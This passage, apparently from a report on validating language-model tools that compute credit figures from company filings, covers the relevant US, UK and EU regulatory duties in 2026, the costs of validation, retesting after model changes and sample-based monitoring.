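The bank decides whether to approve the tool, approve it with conditions or reject it. The evidence for this decision should include the tool's intermediate steps, because a correct answer can come from an unsuitable source, such as a news article instead of the filing. If an answer is wrong, the bank can give the tool the right pages and ask again. If the tool then answers correctly, the error was probably in the search.

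Payzun and colleagues work for Prometeia, a consulting firm, and draw on their experience validating such systems. They report no experiment showing that their approach prevents errors, and their firm could benefit if banks adopted it. But independent results support their central point. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, did well on FinChain but scored close to zero on Finance Agent, where it had to use search tools.

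### What the rules cover in late 2026

None of the main US, UK and EU rules sets an accuracy standard for calculations that language models make from company filings, but existing duties still apply to the people who use the results.

**US banks.** The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple arithmetic such as a spreadsheet calculation, so it doesn't cover the credit tool for both reasons. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices, and they expect banks to decide on controls for excluded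 tools through their own risk management.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the other two regulators. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

In November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework creates no requirements, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank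 Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Banks should still expect regulators to ask about their use of AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that federal regulators had begun doing so in routine examinations by June. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

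The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit risk. They apply to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. Their definition of a model is broader than the US one and includes models with qualitative outputs. The original text doesn't exclude generative AI, but it has no specific test for calculations by language models.

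Duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on what a system is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not calculating a company's leverage from its annual report. The bank could face much stricter duties if it used the tool to assess individuals' creditworthiness. For example, high-risk systems must record events automatically. Payzun and colleagues note that a provisional agreement in May 2026 delayed some of the high-risk requirements.

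Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a US public company must assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. This duty applies whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model calculated a figure. A company's controls have a *material weakness* if there is a reasonable possibility that they would miss a material error, even if no published number is wrong. A company that lets a language model calculate figures for its 10-K therefore needs a control that would catch the model's mistakes.

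Audit regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. US audit standards on technology-assisted analysis, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, require auditors to evaluate whether the electronic information they use is reliable. In 2024, staff at the US audit regulator reported that firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that people remained responsible for the work. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in 2025. The council's review of the six largest firms found that they did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality. These documents don't specify how accurate a language model's calculation must be to count as audit evidence.

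Firms therefore have to set their own standards, and many may not have done so. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings also reported a formal policy for governing it, though some of the others may have one they didn't mention. The paper also reports that 88% of finance professionals had no working governance framework for AI agents, but that figure comes from an opt-in LinkedIn poll.

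### The case for lighter validation

Validation can cost more than the errors it prevents. At $100 an hour, the 530 hours of preparation for the bank's test cost $53,000. If analysts check 10,000 draft figures a year, with a 5% error rate and the costs assumed earlier, they miss 200 errors, which cost $40,000. Even if the test led to improvements that halved that cost, the bank would save only $20,000 a year. For 10,000 figures that enter an investment model, the same improvements would save $400,000.

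People also make mistakes. The finance professionals who answered FinQA questions gave answers that didn't match the reference about 9% of the time. If analysts working by hand leave errors in 3% of figures, while the tool and a reviewer together leave them in 2%, each month of delay in approving the tool results in more errors than using it would.

These costs are invented, and there is little direct evidence about the trade-off. The argument also assumes that reviewers keep checking carefully, but they may pay less attention to a tool that is nearly always right. A tool that overlooks finance leases may also do so for every borrower that has them, whereas one analyst's mistakes usually affect a few companies.

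An alternative that takes less work is to run the tool in the background for a month while analysts work as usual. The analysts' finished calculations serve as reference answers, so someone else needs to examine only the differences and a sample of the matches. This is enough if the tool produces drafts that people will check, but it would miss rare critical errors in figures that nobody will check again. The US bank guidance also bases the level of scrutiny on the importance of the models it covers. If a model is immaterial, a bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

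### Retesting after a change

Approval applies to one version of the system. Payzun and colleagues recommend retesting after a change to the language model, prompt, search software or tools the model can call. The test should include questions the system previously answered correctly, its known failures and high-risk cases.

Testers need to compare the results question by question. Suppose the old version got 760 of 800 questions right. The new version corrects 30 of the errors but gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, so accuracy rises from 95% to 97.3%. If two of those 12 errors hide covenant breaches, the new version exceeds the limit on critical errors despite its higher score.

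Retesting is much cheaper than the original test because the reference answers already exist. One run of all 800 questions costs about $3,900 at the price used in the test plan. But developers will gradually learn the old questions, so questions about new filings should be added regularly.

A change of data source may also require new reference answers. If the bank replaces original 10-Ks with a vendor's database of restated figures, the figure for last year's revenue may change, and a correct answer will then no longer match the old reference.

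The supplier may also change the model without the bank noticing. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical fund whose results shift after a supplier updates a model, although no single part of the system is broken and no alarm goes off. The bank can ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice of updates. It can also run the same small set of questions every week and investigate if previously stable answers change.

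Extending the tool to a new task, such as quarterly reports, counts as a change too.

### Monitoring in use

Analysts can report only the errors they notice, so the bank should also recheck a random sample of the figures they accepted. Suppose it rechecks 100 figures a month and expects about 3% to be wrong. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once in 32 months. If the true error rate rises to 8%, it has a 70% chance of noticing in the first month.

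A sample of this size will usually miss rare errors. A critical error that affects one figure in 500 would appear in only about 18% of monthly samples. The OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For the credit tool, software could check the unit and period of every figure, and a person could recalculate every ratio close to a covenant limit.

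The bank should also record the model version, prompt, filing, operands and calculation program behind each figure. If an analyst finds that the tool left finance leases out of one borrower's debt, the bank can search these records for other calculations with the same omission and correct them.
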